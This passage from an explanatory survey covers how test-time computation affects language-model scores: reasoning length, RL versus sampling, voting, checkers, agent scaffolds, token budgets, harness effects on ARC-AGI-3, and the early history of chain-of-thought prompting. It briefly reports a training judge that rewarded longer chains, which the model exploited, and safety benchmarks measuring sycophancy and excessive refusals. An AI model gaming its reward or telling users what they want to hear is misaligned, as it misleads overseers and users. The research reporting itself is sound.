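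Some programs switch thinking off by inserting the marker that ends the thinking section before the model writes anything. The model then starts its answer, but may still reason there. Ronacher has seen older models with thinking disabled write their thoughts into a command-line tool instead. Scores measured with thinking off may therefore include answers that the model reasoned through first.

Worked examples in a prompt, which once taught models to reason, may now also keep their reasoning too short. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer solutions in the examples generally raised its developers' models' scores on MATH500. On harder problems, the examples could limit how long a model reasoned, so the developers left them out and let the model choose the length.

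### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Greater effort usually takes longer and costs more, and it can also make answers worse. Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, had models reason at different lengths and looked for tasks on which accuracy fell as reasoning grew. They didn't find this on standard arithmetic benchmarks, and mostly didn't find it on an older collection of tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. So they built five tasks to find conditions that cause the problem, and counted a change only if it exceeded 2% in accuracy (or 0.05 in prediction error) and the confidence intervals didn't overlap.

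They found such conditions. Because they designed the tasks for this purpose, the results show that longer reasoning can do harm but not how often it does so in ordinary use. The losses on everyday physics in *BrainBench* suggest that the problem also occurs on tasks that weren't built to expose it.

Much of the extra text in long chains of thought does little to improve the answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what reasoning models write after they first reach an answer and found that they mostly confirm it. This checking used many tokens but raised accuracy only marginally, so a program could stop the model early with little loss.

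Some of this length may come from training. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT* describes a developer that used a second model to judge responses on general tasks. The judge preferred longer chains of thought, so the model in training learned to write longer ones, and the developer had to keep correcting the judge.

Different rewards can reverse the effect. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a model that answers questions about sound did far worse when it reasoned for longer. Its results were erratic after standard reinforcement learning. When the researchers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning and penalised needless length, accuracy peaked at 77.1% with 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. The best length depends on the model and the task, so anyone who runs the same kind of question many times should compare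 several effort levels instead of assuming the highest is best.

### Does training add ability or bring it out?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. If it only makes them more reliable, the training is a form of elicitation, and the original model could already solve the same problems, though rarely.

Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They compared base models with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning, and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. With one attempt, the trained models did better. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about nine points at k = 128. They found similar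 patterns in programming and in problems involving images.

An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero, so the average success rate for one attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A, and its chance on B is

1 − 0.98^256 ≈ 99%

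The trained model never solves B. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, training raised first-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

With hundreds of attempts, a model can also reach a right answer by luck. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. For 24 of 25 such problems, the base model had written at least one correct chain of reasoning. Luck therefore doesn't explain the result on GSM8K, and it is unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

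The researchers also found that the base model would have been likely to write the trained model's solutions, though they checked only two problems. In contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's chains beat its base model at every k, presumably because it had acquired ways of reasoning from the stronger model.

#### Getting the gains without training

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's likely solutions more likely, a different way of sampling should achieve much the same. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried this by sampling whole responses in proportion to p^α, where p is the model's probability for the response and α = 4. This favours responses that were already probable.

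Testers have long used a simpler method, low-temperature sampling, which applies the same power to one token at a time. The two methods can favour different answers. Suppose a model can write only three responses: "ab" with probability 0.4, and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.3 each. The first token is more likely to be "b", and at α = 4 low-temperature sampling chooses "b" about 84% of the time. But the most probable whole response starts with "a". Sampling whole responses from p^4 gives "ab" a weight of 0.4^4 = 0.0256 and the other two a combined weight of 2 × 0.3^4 = 0.0162, so the first token is "a" about 61% of the time. Sampling this way can therefore avoid a likely first token that leads only to less probable responses.

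Nobody can list every possible response to a real question, so Karan and Du approximate p^4. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version x′ or the old one x. It switches to x′ with probability

min(1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)])

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. After ten such rounds, the model adds another block. The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly with one final response per question. GRPO training used problems from the same source as MATH500.

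| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sampling from p^4 | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO training | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Sampling came close to training on MATH500 and GPQA and beat it on programming. But low temperature alone accounts for most of the gain, so the untrained model's low scores in the first row are partly due to ordinary sampling. The method's largest lead over training, 59.8 points on HumanEval with the model Phi-3.5-mini, is weak evidence about sampling because training had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

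With repeated attempts on MATH500, sampling from p^4 also kept the base model's variety, which GRPO lost. Sampling this way generated nearly nine times as many tokens as a normal response. Later work tries to improve on the method. For instance, *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty to guide the sampling.

#### Replies from 2026

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that more reliable steps can let a model solve new problems. Errors compound over a long chain, so a model that almost never solves a 100-step problem, even in 256 attempts, could solve it fairly often if training raised its reliability from 90% to 99% per step, without teaching it any new kind of step.

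*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) responds directly to Yue and colleagues. It tracks problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and finds that a noticeable share became solvable during training. Over time, the model also lost the ability to solve other problems, which hid this gain in the total. The paper attributes the losses to training for too long on problems the model can already solve.

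Tracking only the problems a model failed before training exaggerates the gain from training. A model that solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts has about a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row, and it might succeed in a second set of 256 attempts without any training. A further experiment avoids this bias and gives better evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed in all of eight attempts, its overall pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

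The order of training stages may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on solutions to the same questions improved pass@1 but not pass@k at larger k. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model improved both pass@1 and pass@32. But Yue and colleagues also trained base models directly and found that some base models overtook their trained versions only at k in the hundreds, so an improvement at pass@32 doesn't show that the trained model would stay ahead at larger k.

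Other experiments test whether models learn to combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by joining two simpler ones, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models learned to combine given numbers to reach a target, then solved puzzles whose solutions had a structure that was absent from their training. These results show that training carries over to new combinations, though a base model might find some of these solutions with enough attempts.

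Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that whether reinforcement learning helps depends on the state of the base model. Qu trained three small models on artificial tasks that combine simple operations. Some could perform every operation reliably but still didn't improve with reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that the training could reward. After modest fine-tuning on combined solutions, they sometimes solved the full tasks, and reinforcement learning then helped a great deal.

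This fits the eight attempts at the bakery problem, where the model learns only if at least one attempt succeeds. It also explains why Yue and colleagues found mostly elicitation while others found new combinations. Reinforcement learning can make a one-in-a-hundred solution routine and may then reach harder problems, but it needs some initial success. Based on tests on one model family, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that developers protect the rare solutions a model already has and use other methods, such as distillation or tools, to add ones it lacks.

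All these experiments used open models that are small by commercial standards, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result. The comparison is also becoming harder to repeat, because some base models, such as AliceAI's, now go through a reasoning stage before reinforcement learning, so the versions before and after it have both learned to reason.

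## Repeated answers, tools and larger token budgets

A model that already reasons at length may still do better with more computation per question. The person running it can sample several answers and choose one, give the model tools inside a scaffold, or let it work for longer. The gains range from zero to tens of percentage points, and many of the largest require some way to recognise a right answer.

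### Voting over several answers

Majority voting is the simplest way to combine several answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* by sampling 40 step-by-step responses to each question.

With a single chain of thought, in which the model always chose its most probable next token, PaLM scored 56.5% on GSM8K. Voting raised this to 74.4%. It also raised PaLM's score from 35.8% to 48.3% on the algebra problems of AQuA, but only from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA.

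Voting doesn't help on every question. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A vote over five samples is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

10 × 0.6^3 × 0.4^2 + 5 × 0.6^4 × 0.4 + 0.6^5 ≈ 0.68

The 10 and the 5 count the ways exactly three or exactly four of the five samples can be right. If each sample is right with probability 0.4, the same calculation gives about 0.32. Voting therefore makes the model more likely to give the answer it already favours, even if that answer is wrong. With 41 samples, the two figures become roughly 0.9 and 0.1. A test with equal numbers of both kinds of question would give an average score of 50% with or without voting, even though voting changed the chance of success on every question.

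When there are more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win a vote. Suppose a model gets the right answer to the bakery problem, 105, in 40% of samples, and the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong totals. A vote over many samples will almost always return 105, even though most of the samples are wrong. But if most samples fail to subtract the 286 rolls sold, the vote will return 391.

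Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each response by the probability the model assigned to it. When they adjusted the probabilities for length, this method scored 74.1% on GSM8K, almost the same as a simple vote, because the model assigned similar probabilities to all its responses. The probabilities therefore did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

A vote also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters. Two essays on the same question will almost never be identical, so the tester would first need a way to decide whether they agree.

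### Choosing an answer with a checker

Another approach is to generate several answers and have a checker choose the best. The checker might be a set of software tests, a person or another model. Unlike a vote, it can pick out a right answer that appears only once in 100 attempts.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a checker that Cobbe and colleagues built for mathematical word problems. A model attempted 7,500 training problems, and Cobbe and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy of it to predict which attempts were right. For each new problem, the original model wrote 100 solutions and the copy rated them all, which took about 200 times as much computation as writing one solution.

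A checker that makes mistakes becomes less useful as problems get harder. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and a program returns one of the accepted answers at random. If the model is right 10% of the time, then out of 1,000 samples the checker accepts 100 right answers and about 45 wrong ones, so the returned answer has about a 69% chance of being right. If the model is right only 1% of the time, the checker accepts ten right answers and about 50 wrong ones, and that chance falls to about 17%. Drawing more samples wouldn't help, because it would add right and wrong answers in the same proportions.

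When a program returns the answer that a checker rates highest, a single wrong answer can win if the checker overrates that kind of mistake. Drawing more samples makes such an answer more likely to appear. Voting is safer against unusual mistakes, but a checker is safer when the mistake is common and the checker can recognise it.

### Inside an agent scaffold

In an agent scaffold, the model works over many turns and can use what it finds out along the way, whereas each sample so far has been a complete answer written in one go. McFadyen and colleagues used a common design called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. On FrontierMath, the model has to submit a short Python function that returns the answer. The following run is invented but uses the rules of their experiment.

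1. The scaffold sends the model a counting problem and a description of its tools: a command line, Python and a tool for submitting answers. The model reasons, using at most 16,000 tokens, and plans to count some small cases first.
2. The model writes a program to count them. The scaffold runs the program on an isolated machine and adds the output to the conversation.
3. The model reads the output, notices a pattern and tests it on a larger case. This program takes more than 180 seconds, so the scaffold stops it and returns an error message. The model writes a faster program.
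4. After many such turns, the conversation exceeds 130,000 tokens. The model writes a summary of the earlier turns, and the scaffold replaces them with it. This step is called compaction.
5. The model submits its function. The scaffold runs it and checks the result.
6. If the answer is wrong, the scaffold either tells the model so or says only that it has saved the answer, depending on the version of the experiment. It then asks the model to refine its answer or try a different approach, and the loop continues.

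The run ends when the model uses up its token budget or when another model judges that the first keeps submitting the same answer. In the version with feedback, the run also ends when the model answers correctly.

The tools do exact calculations, as the solvers did in Sprague and colleagues' tests, and their output can also show that a plan was wrong. The summary in step 4 is a weak point because the model may retry a failed approach if the summary leaves it out.

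A token budget in the millions is smaller than it sounds, because the model normally rereads the conversation on every turn and each reading counts toward the budget. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, use about 16 million tokens. That is about 64,000 tokens per turn, most of which is presumably earlier conversation.

### What larger budgets add

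McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute ran three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on its submissions and five without. The models had tools on TerminalBench (a set of command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath. On Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, they could only reason and submit answers.

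The table shows how many percentage points the models gained on average when their budget rose from the top of the usual range to the researchers' limit. The ± figures show the spread around each average.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 ± 12.8 | 11.9 ± 10.1 |
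| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 ± 7.5 | 15.5 ± 12.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.4 | 1.2 ± 0.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.5 ± 0.5 |

The gains were near zero on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, but the researchers increased the token budget by very different amounts. On HealthBench, they raised it about 600-fold, so extra tokens seem to be of little use there, at least in this scaffold. On SWE-Bench Pro, the usual budget was already large and they didn't quite double it, so we can't infer much about what a tenfold increase would do.

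The FrontierMath gain is only about one and a half of the 12 problems. The problems came from the benchmark's public set, so some may also have been in the newer models' training data.

#### The effect of feedback

In most ordinary use, nobody tells the model whether its answer is right. Someone who asks an expert-level question usually can't judge the answer, though a programmer with a good set of tests can.

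Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Between the first submission and the last, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model with feedback could have solved by trying every option. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmitting added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on the other three benchmarks.

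Even the scores without feedback are higher than a user could expect, because a run counted as successful if any of its submissions was right, and the model wasn't told which one was. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct answers and the scores didn't change. In a small pilot, having a language model choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

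On HealthBench, larger token budgets added almost nothing to the success rate, but allowing more than one submission raised it by 14.2 points. Both results can hold because nearly all of that gain came from the first three submissions, which probably fit within the usual budget since the answers are short.

#### Newer models and harder tasks

At large token budgets, newer models generally scored higher than older ones, mainly because they could solve more tasks and solved them more reliably. They didn't consistently use fewer tokens per solved task. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early while most of the newer models kept improving, so testing only at a low budget would have understated the progress from older to newer models. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets.

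They also reanalysed earlier tests of computer hacking, which always included feedback. On 71 tasks that required a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Another test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving, apparently because it got stuck, whereas Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, levelled off after completing most of the steps.

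### One long run or ten short ones

A tester can spend a fixed token budget on one long run or divide it among several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, and counted the ten runs as a success if any of them solved the task. The table gives success rates at the largest budget, averaged over the six models.

| Benchmark | One long run (%) | Ten short runs (%) |
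|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1 | 78.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 |

Starting again helped most on the two benchmarks without tools, where a fresh attempt loses little. On the other benchmarks, a model first has to explore its surroundings or build up partial results, and each short run has to repeat that work. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget into shorter runs helped only once the total reached about 9 million tokens, and three of the newest models still did better with one long run.

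These figures measure pass@k, so reaching them in practice would require a perfect checker. On HealthBench they also depend on the choice of cut-off, because the researchers split its continuous scores into successes and failures at the median.

### The same model in three scaffolds

McFadyen and colleagues used one scaffold throughout, so their results don't show how much its design matters. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) kept the questions fixed and changed the scaffold. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace gave five models three attempts at each of 139 GAIA questions, 53 from the easiest level and 86 from the next.

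One scaffold was a ReAct loop. In another, the model alternated between a planner that divided the task into parts, an actor that carried them out with tools, and a rater that reviewed the progress. In the third, the model wrote a full plan without tools, and then a fresh copy of the model carried it out.

The largest difference was on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffold. This figure excludes runs stopped by a software bug, which ended about a fifth of Opus's runs in the two planning scaffolds. If those runs count as failures, the difference falls to 14 points. Counting them all as failures understates the planning scaffolds' accuracy, but excluding them could overstate it if the bug was more common in long runs on hard questions. The true difference is probably between 14 and 28 points.

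Other details make the result harder to interpret. The ReAct scaffold had a web browser, while the planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so the tools may account for some of the difference. Starace also ran all five models with built-in reasoning switched off, mainly to limit costs. A separate planning stage may add less to a model that already plans during its built-in reasoning.

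Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. After he excluded the runs affected by the bug, he found the opposite among the three Claude models on the harder questions, where Opus, the most capable, gained the most from planning. GPT-5.5's scores varied across the three scaffolds by only 6 points on these questions and by 4 on the easier ones. Such small differences may mean little, because chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of three scores even if the scaffolds were equally good.

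More elaborate scaffolds didn't always cost more. On the harder questions, the planning scaffolds made fewer tool calls than the ReAct loop and recovered from mistakes more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro with a plan written in advance was the most accurate and cheapest combination on these questions.

### Scaffolds and measured safety

A scaffold can also change how safe a model appears. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared direct questions with three scaffolds in just over 60,000 evaluations of six models. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

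A ReAct loop and a scaffold with several cooperating agents each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. This design splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model, and has a final copy combine the results. On multiple-choice questions, the splitting step usually removed the answer options, and only the final copy received them.

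Removing the answer options changes safety scores even without a scaffold. When Gringras asked the same questions without options, scores rose by 4.8 points on bias and 19.6 on sycophancy. The two formats need different scoring methods, so the increases don't show that the models became safer. But they make it unlikely that map-reduce lowered scores simply because open-ended answers are less safe. The loss may instead come from the final step, where one copy has to match the others' answers to options those copies never saw.

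The averages hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. So even if a scaffold makes little difference on average, a developer can't assume that a model's safety score from direct questions will hold for a product built around it. Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build most of the test software and asks for an independent replication using software built with another model. The map-reduce result held when he left Opus out.

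### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another on the same benchmark. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it efficiently. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is

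(human actions / model actions)^2

with a maximum of 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore gets only 25% for the level. Forgetting something and having to explore again is costly, even if the model eventually wins.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described such forgetting in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a harness, discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and short notes about them, but not the plans behind the moves. In the cups puzzle, this would be like having to work out the ball's position again after every swap.

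OpenAI changed two settings to keep the private reasoning between actions and to compact old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself and has an interest in higher scores, but the result for Astra comes from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

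| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, the two harnesses differ by 35.9 points, and the higher-scoring run cost less, about $17,300 compared with $26,100. In the Standard harness, more effort generally helped, though Astra did worse at low effort than with none. In the Provider Adapter harness, effort made almost no difference, apparently because the model could keep what it had worked out and so gained little from thinking longer before each action.

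ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and believes that a future AI with general, human-like ability should be able to solve the games through that interface. It uses the Provider Adapter harness to measure what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, and says it isn't claiming that Astra has reached general, human-like ability.

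One objection to the higher score is that it reflects engineering for the benchmark, as some harnesses do. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-made harness on a game the harness's designers knew, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, if the tester reports them and the cost. Preserved reasoning and compaction meet that condition, so the higher score is the better guide to what Astra can do in ordinary products, while the lower one is better for comparing it with other companies' models.

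Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

### Expressing gains as training compute

Ten points on a mathematics benchmark and ten points on a test of medical advice are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses an improvement as the amount of extra training that would have produced the same result. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score with the help of a method, and an unaided model would need compute C′ to reach that score, then

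compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

One of their examples compares two versions of PaLM, with 62 billion and 540 billion weights, both trained on 780 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the smaller model took about 2.9 × 10^23 operations and the larger about 2.5 × 10^24, a ratio of nearly 9. On GSM8K, step-by-step prompting raised the smaller model's score by more than switching to the larger model did, so the compute-equivalent gain was at least about 9.

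The table shows some of their other estimates. Most are lower bounds, because the researchers often knew only that the improved model had beaten a larger one.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | About 2 on two benchmarks, over 26 on another | 5 to 50 times |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search and other tools | From 1 (no gain) to over 20 | Unchanged |
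| Choosing from 100 solutions with a trained checker | Over 26 in mathematics | 200 times |
| An agent scaffold for programming | Over 10 | 80 times |

The gain covers only training computation, not the extra computation for each answer. Using 200 times the usual computation on a single important question may still take very little compared with training a larger model, but a service that answers millions of questions a day could use more computation this way than the larger model would.

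AISI's range of five to twenty times probably comes from this survey, but it is narrower than the survey's findings. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the methods were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text, combined with majority voting, was worth an increase of more than 2,000 times on two mathematics benchmarks.

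The range describes models from 2023 and earlier, and it may no longer hold. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so models already have some of these gains before a user does anything. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting in more recent models. They also relied on published results, and researchers are more likely to publish methods that work.

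Part of the problem with scaffolds is that the ratio is sometimes undefined. If a model without tools can't do a task at all, such as operating laboratory equipment, no amount of extra training would let it match the model with tools. Gains from different methods also can't simply be multiplied. If step-by-step prompting gives a gain of 9 times and a checker gives 26 times, using both wouldn't necessarily give 234 times, because they may fix the same mistakes.

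## How chain of thought went from game players to research papers

People used step-by-step prompting before any research paper had measured it. Players of a text adventure game got GPT-3 to work through arithmetic in July 2020, about 18 months before Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting under that name. The players may well have found the method first, but it is much less clear that all later work on it came from them.

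### What the players posted

In AI Dungeon, a player types what their character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. By July 2020 the game had a paid setting called Dragon that ran on GPT-3. OpenAI had published its GPT-3 paper on 28 May and gave direct access only to people it approved, so for many others the game was the easiest way to try the model.

In OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 scored only 29.2% on multiplying two-digit numbers when it answered directly. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, early users of AI Dungeon and OpenAI's service found that they could help the model solve such problems with a fictional dialogue in which a character worked out the answer step by step. For the bakery's 23 × 17, a character might explain that 20 × 17 is 340 and 3 × 17 is 51, which makes 391.

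Gwern keeps the best record of the posts, a directory of links. It lists three anonymous items from 4chan, a message board that deletes old threads. In one, people on a video-game board talk to Holo, a wolf deity from a Japanese fantasy series. Another is a screenshot of arithmetic in a scene with Lilly, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*. The third is a set of more examples.

The directory also lists two tweets from 17 July 2020 by a user called kleptid. One reports that GPT-3 could learn to run a "brute force 'for loop'", which means trying candidate answers in turn and checking each. For example, to find which number times 7 makes 91, the model would try 11, then 12, then 13, and stop.

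Only the tweets have an exact date. The directory runs from newest to oldest and lists the 4chan posts below the tweets, which suggests that the posts came first, but it gives only the year for them. It also has at least one date wrong, listing the announcement of Qwen3, a 2025 model, under 2023. Even so, the posts can't be more than about seven weeks older than the tweets, because nobody outside OpenAI had heard of GPT-3 before its paper came out.

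Other users soon reported similar tricks. In 2020, a user called blixt recommended getting GPT-3 to add an "internal monologue" in parentheses, and a writer named Robertson published a post titled *You Can Probably Amplify GPT-3 Directly*. Gwern also lists a result by Brockman with a title that gives a score of 69% on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. OpenAI had reported 49.4% on that test, which is no better than guessing. Brockman's score may be too high because it comes from the development questions, which people can look at while they adjust their prompts. But it covers a whole set of questions, unlike a screenshot of one success.

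Gwern helped to spread the finding by highlighting it on his page about GPT-3. He writes that the later papers "rediscovered" it after EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, had already done so. His account, *NN Inner Monologue*, is partly retrospective, since it dates from 2021 but includes remarks about 2023, and he isn't neutral about a discovery he publicised himself. The dated tweets are therefore better evidence for the timing.

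### How the method reached the literature

Researchers had trained neural networks to write out their reasoning well before GPT-3. In 2017, Ling and colleagues published *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, for which they collected about 100,000 algebra problems with written explanations and trained a model to write an explanation before choosing an answer. Their problems became the AQuA benchmark, which later researchers used to test voting and faithfulness. Three years after the paper, the game players got a general language model to write out its reasoning by changing only what they typed, without training it on worked solutions.

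The first paper to take up the players' method appeared seven months after the tweets. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (February 2021), Reynolds and McDonell argue that a model asked for an immediate verdict has no room to work, like a student taking an exam without scratch paper. They cite kleptid's tweets as evidence that GPT-3 can solve mathematics problems in steps, though they note that a person had guided the model through the procedure. To replace that guidance, they suggest general phrases such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", but they did not measure how well this one worked.

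When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the MATH benchmark in March 2021, however, they reported that models became less accurate if they wrote their own solutions before answering. Many of their experiments used versions of GPT-2, which had at most 1.5 billion weights. Wei and colleagues later found that, among models of that period, written steps helped only very large ones, so the players and Hendrycks and colleagues could both have been right about the models they used. Researchers without access to GPT-3 had little reason to believe the players' screenshots.

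In November 2021, Nye and colleagues published *Show Your Work*, which calls the written steps a "scratchpad". They mainly fine-tuned models to write intermediate results for long additions, polynomials and short computer programs, though they also tried worked examples in the prompt. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues used a few worked examples without fine-tuning. In May, Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with one sentence. By October, Suzgun and colleagues had applied chain-of-thought prompting to the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and one OpenAI model outscored the average human rater on 17 of them.

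The delays below run from kleptid's tweets to the date when each paper first appeared online.

| Paper | Date | Delay (months) | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reynolds and McDonell | 15 February 2021 | 7 | An explanation and general phrases, without scores for step-by-step prompts |
| Nye and colleagues | 30 November 2021 | 16 | Measurements, mostly on models trained to write steps |
| Wei and colleagues | 28 January 2022 | 18 | Controlled tests of worked examples on several families of models |
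| Kojima and colleagues | 24 May 2022 | 22 | Tests of a single instruction, without examples |
| Suzgun and colleagues | 17 October 2022 | 27 | New scores for tasks on which models had looked weak |

The delay is usually given as 18 months, the time it took for careful tests of prompting with written steps to appear. At least some researchers knew of the idea sooner, since Reynolds and McDonell had described it within seven months. The 18-month figure also compares two different methods, because the players gave GPT-3 a scene and some guidance, not a set of solved problems. Their method was closer to what Kojima and colleagues tested, and the delay before that test was 22 months.

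The 27-month delay before the BIG-Bench Hard paper instead reflects how long a large collection of test results stayed out of date. The original BIG-Bench results came out in June 2022, so nobody could have corrected them in 2020. For these tasks, it makes more sense to measure the delay from Wei and colleagues' paper, which Suzgun and colleagues followed in less than nine months. All these delays include the months researchers spent on experiments and writing, so they somewhat overstate how long the researchers took to learn of the method.

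### Did the industry copy the players?

In April 2026 The Atlantic published *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI "Reasoning"* by the journalist Alex Reisner. His website summarizes the argument: AI companies claim their chatbots can reason, while the industry is "just copying a trick" that gamers on 4chan invented in 2020. The argument makes two claims, that the gamers were first and that the industry copied them, and the evidence for each is quite different.

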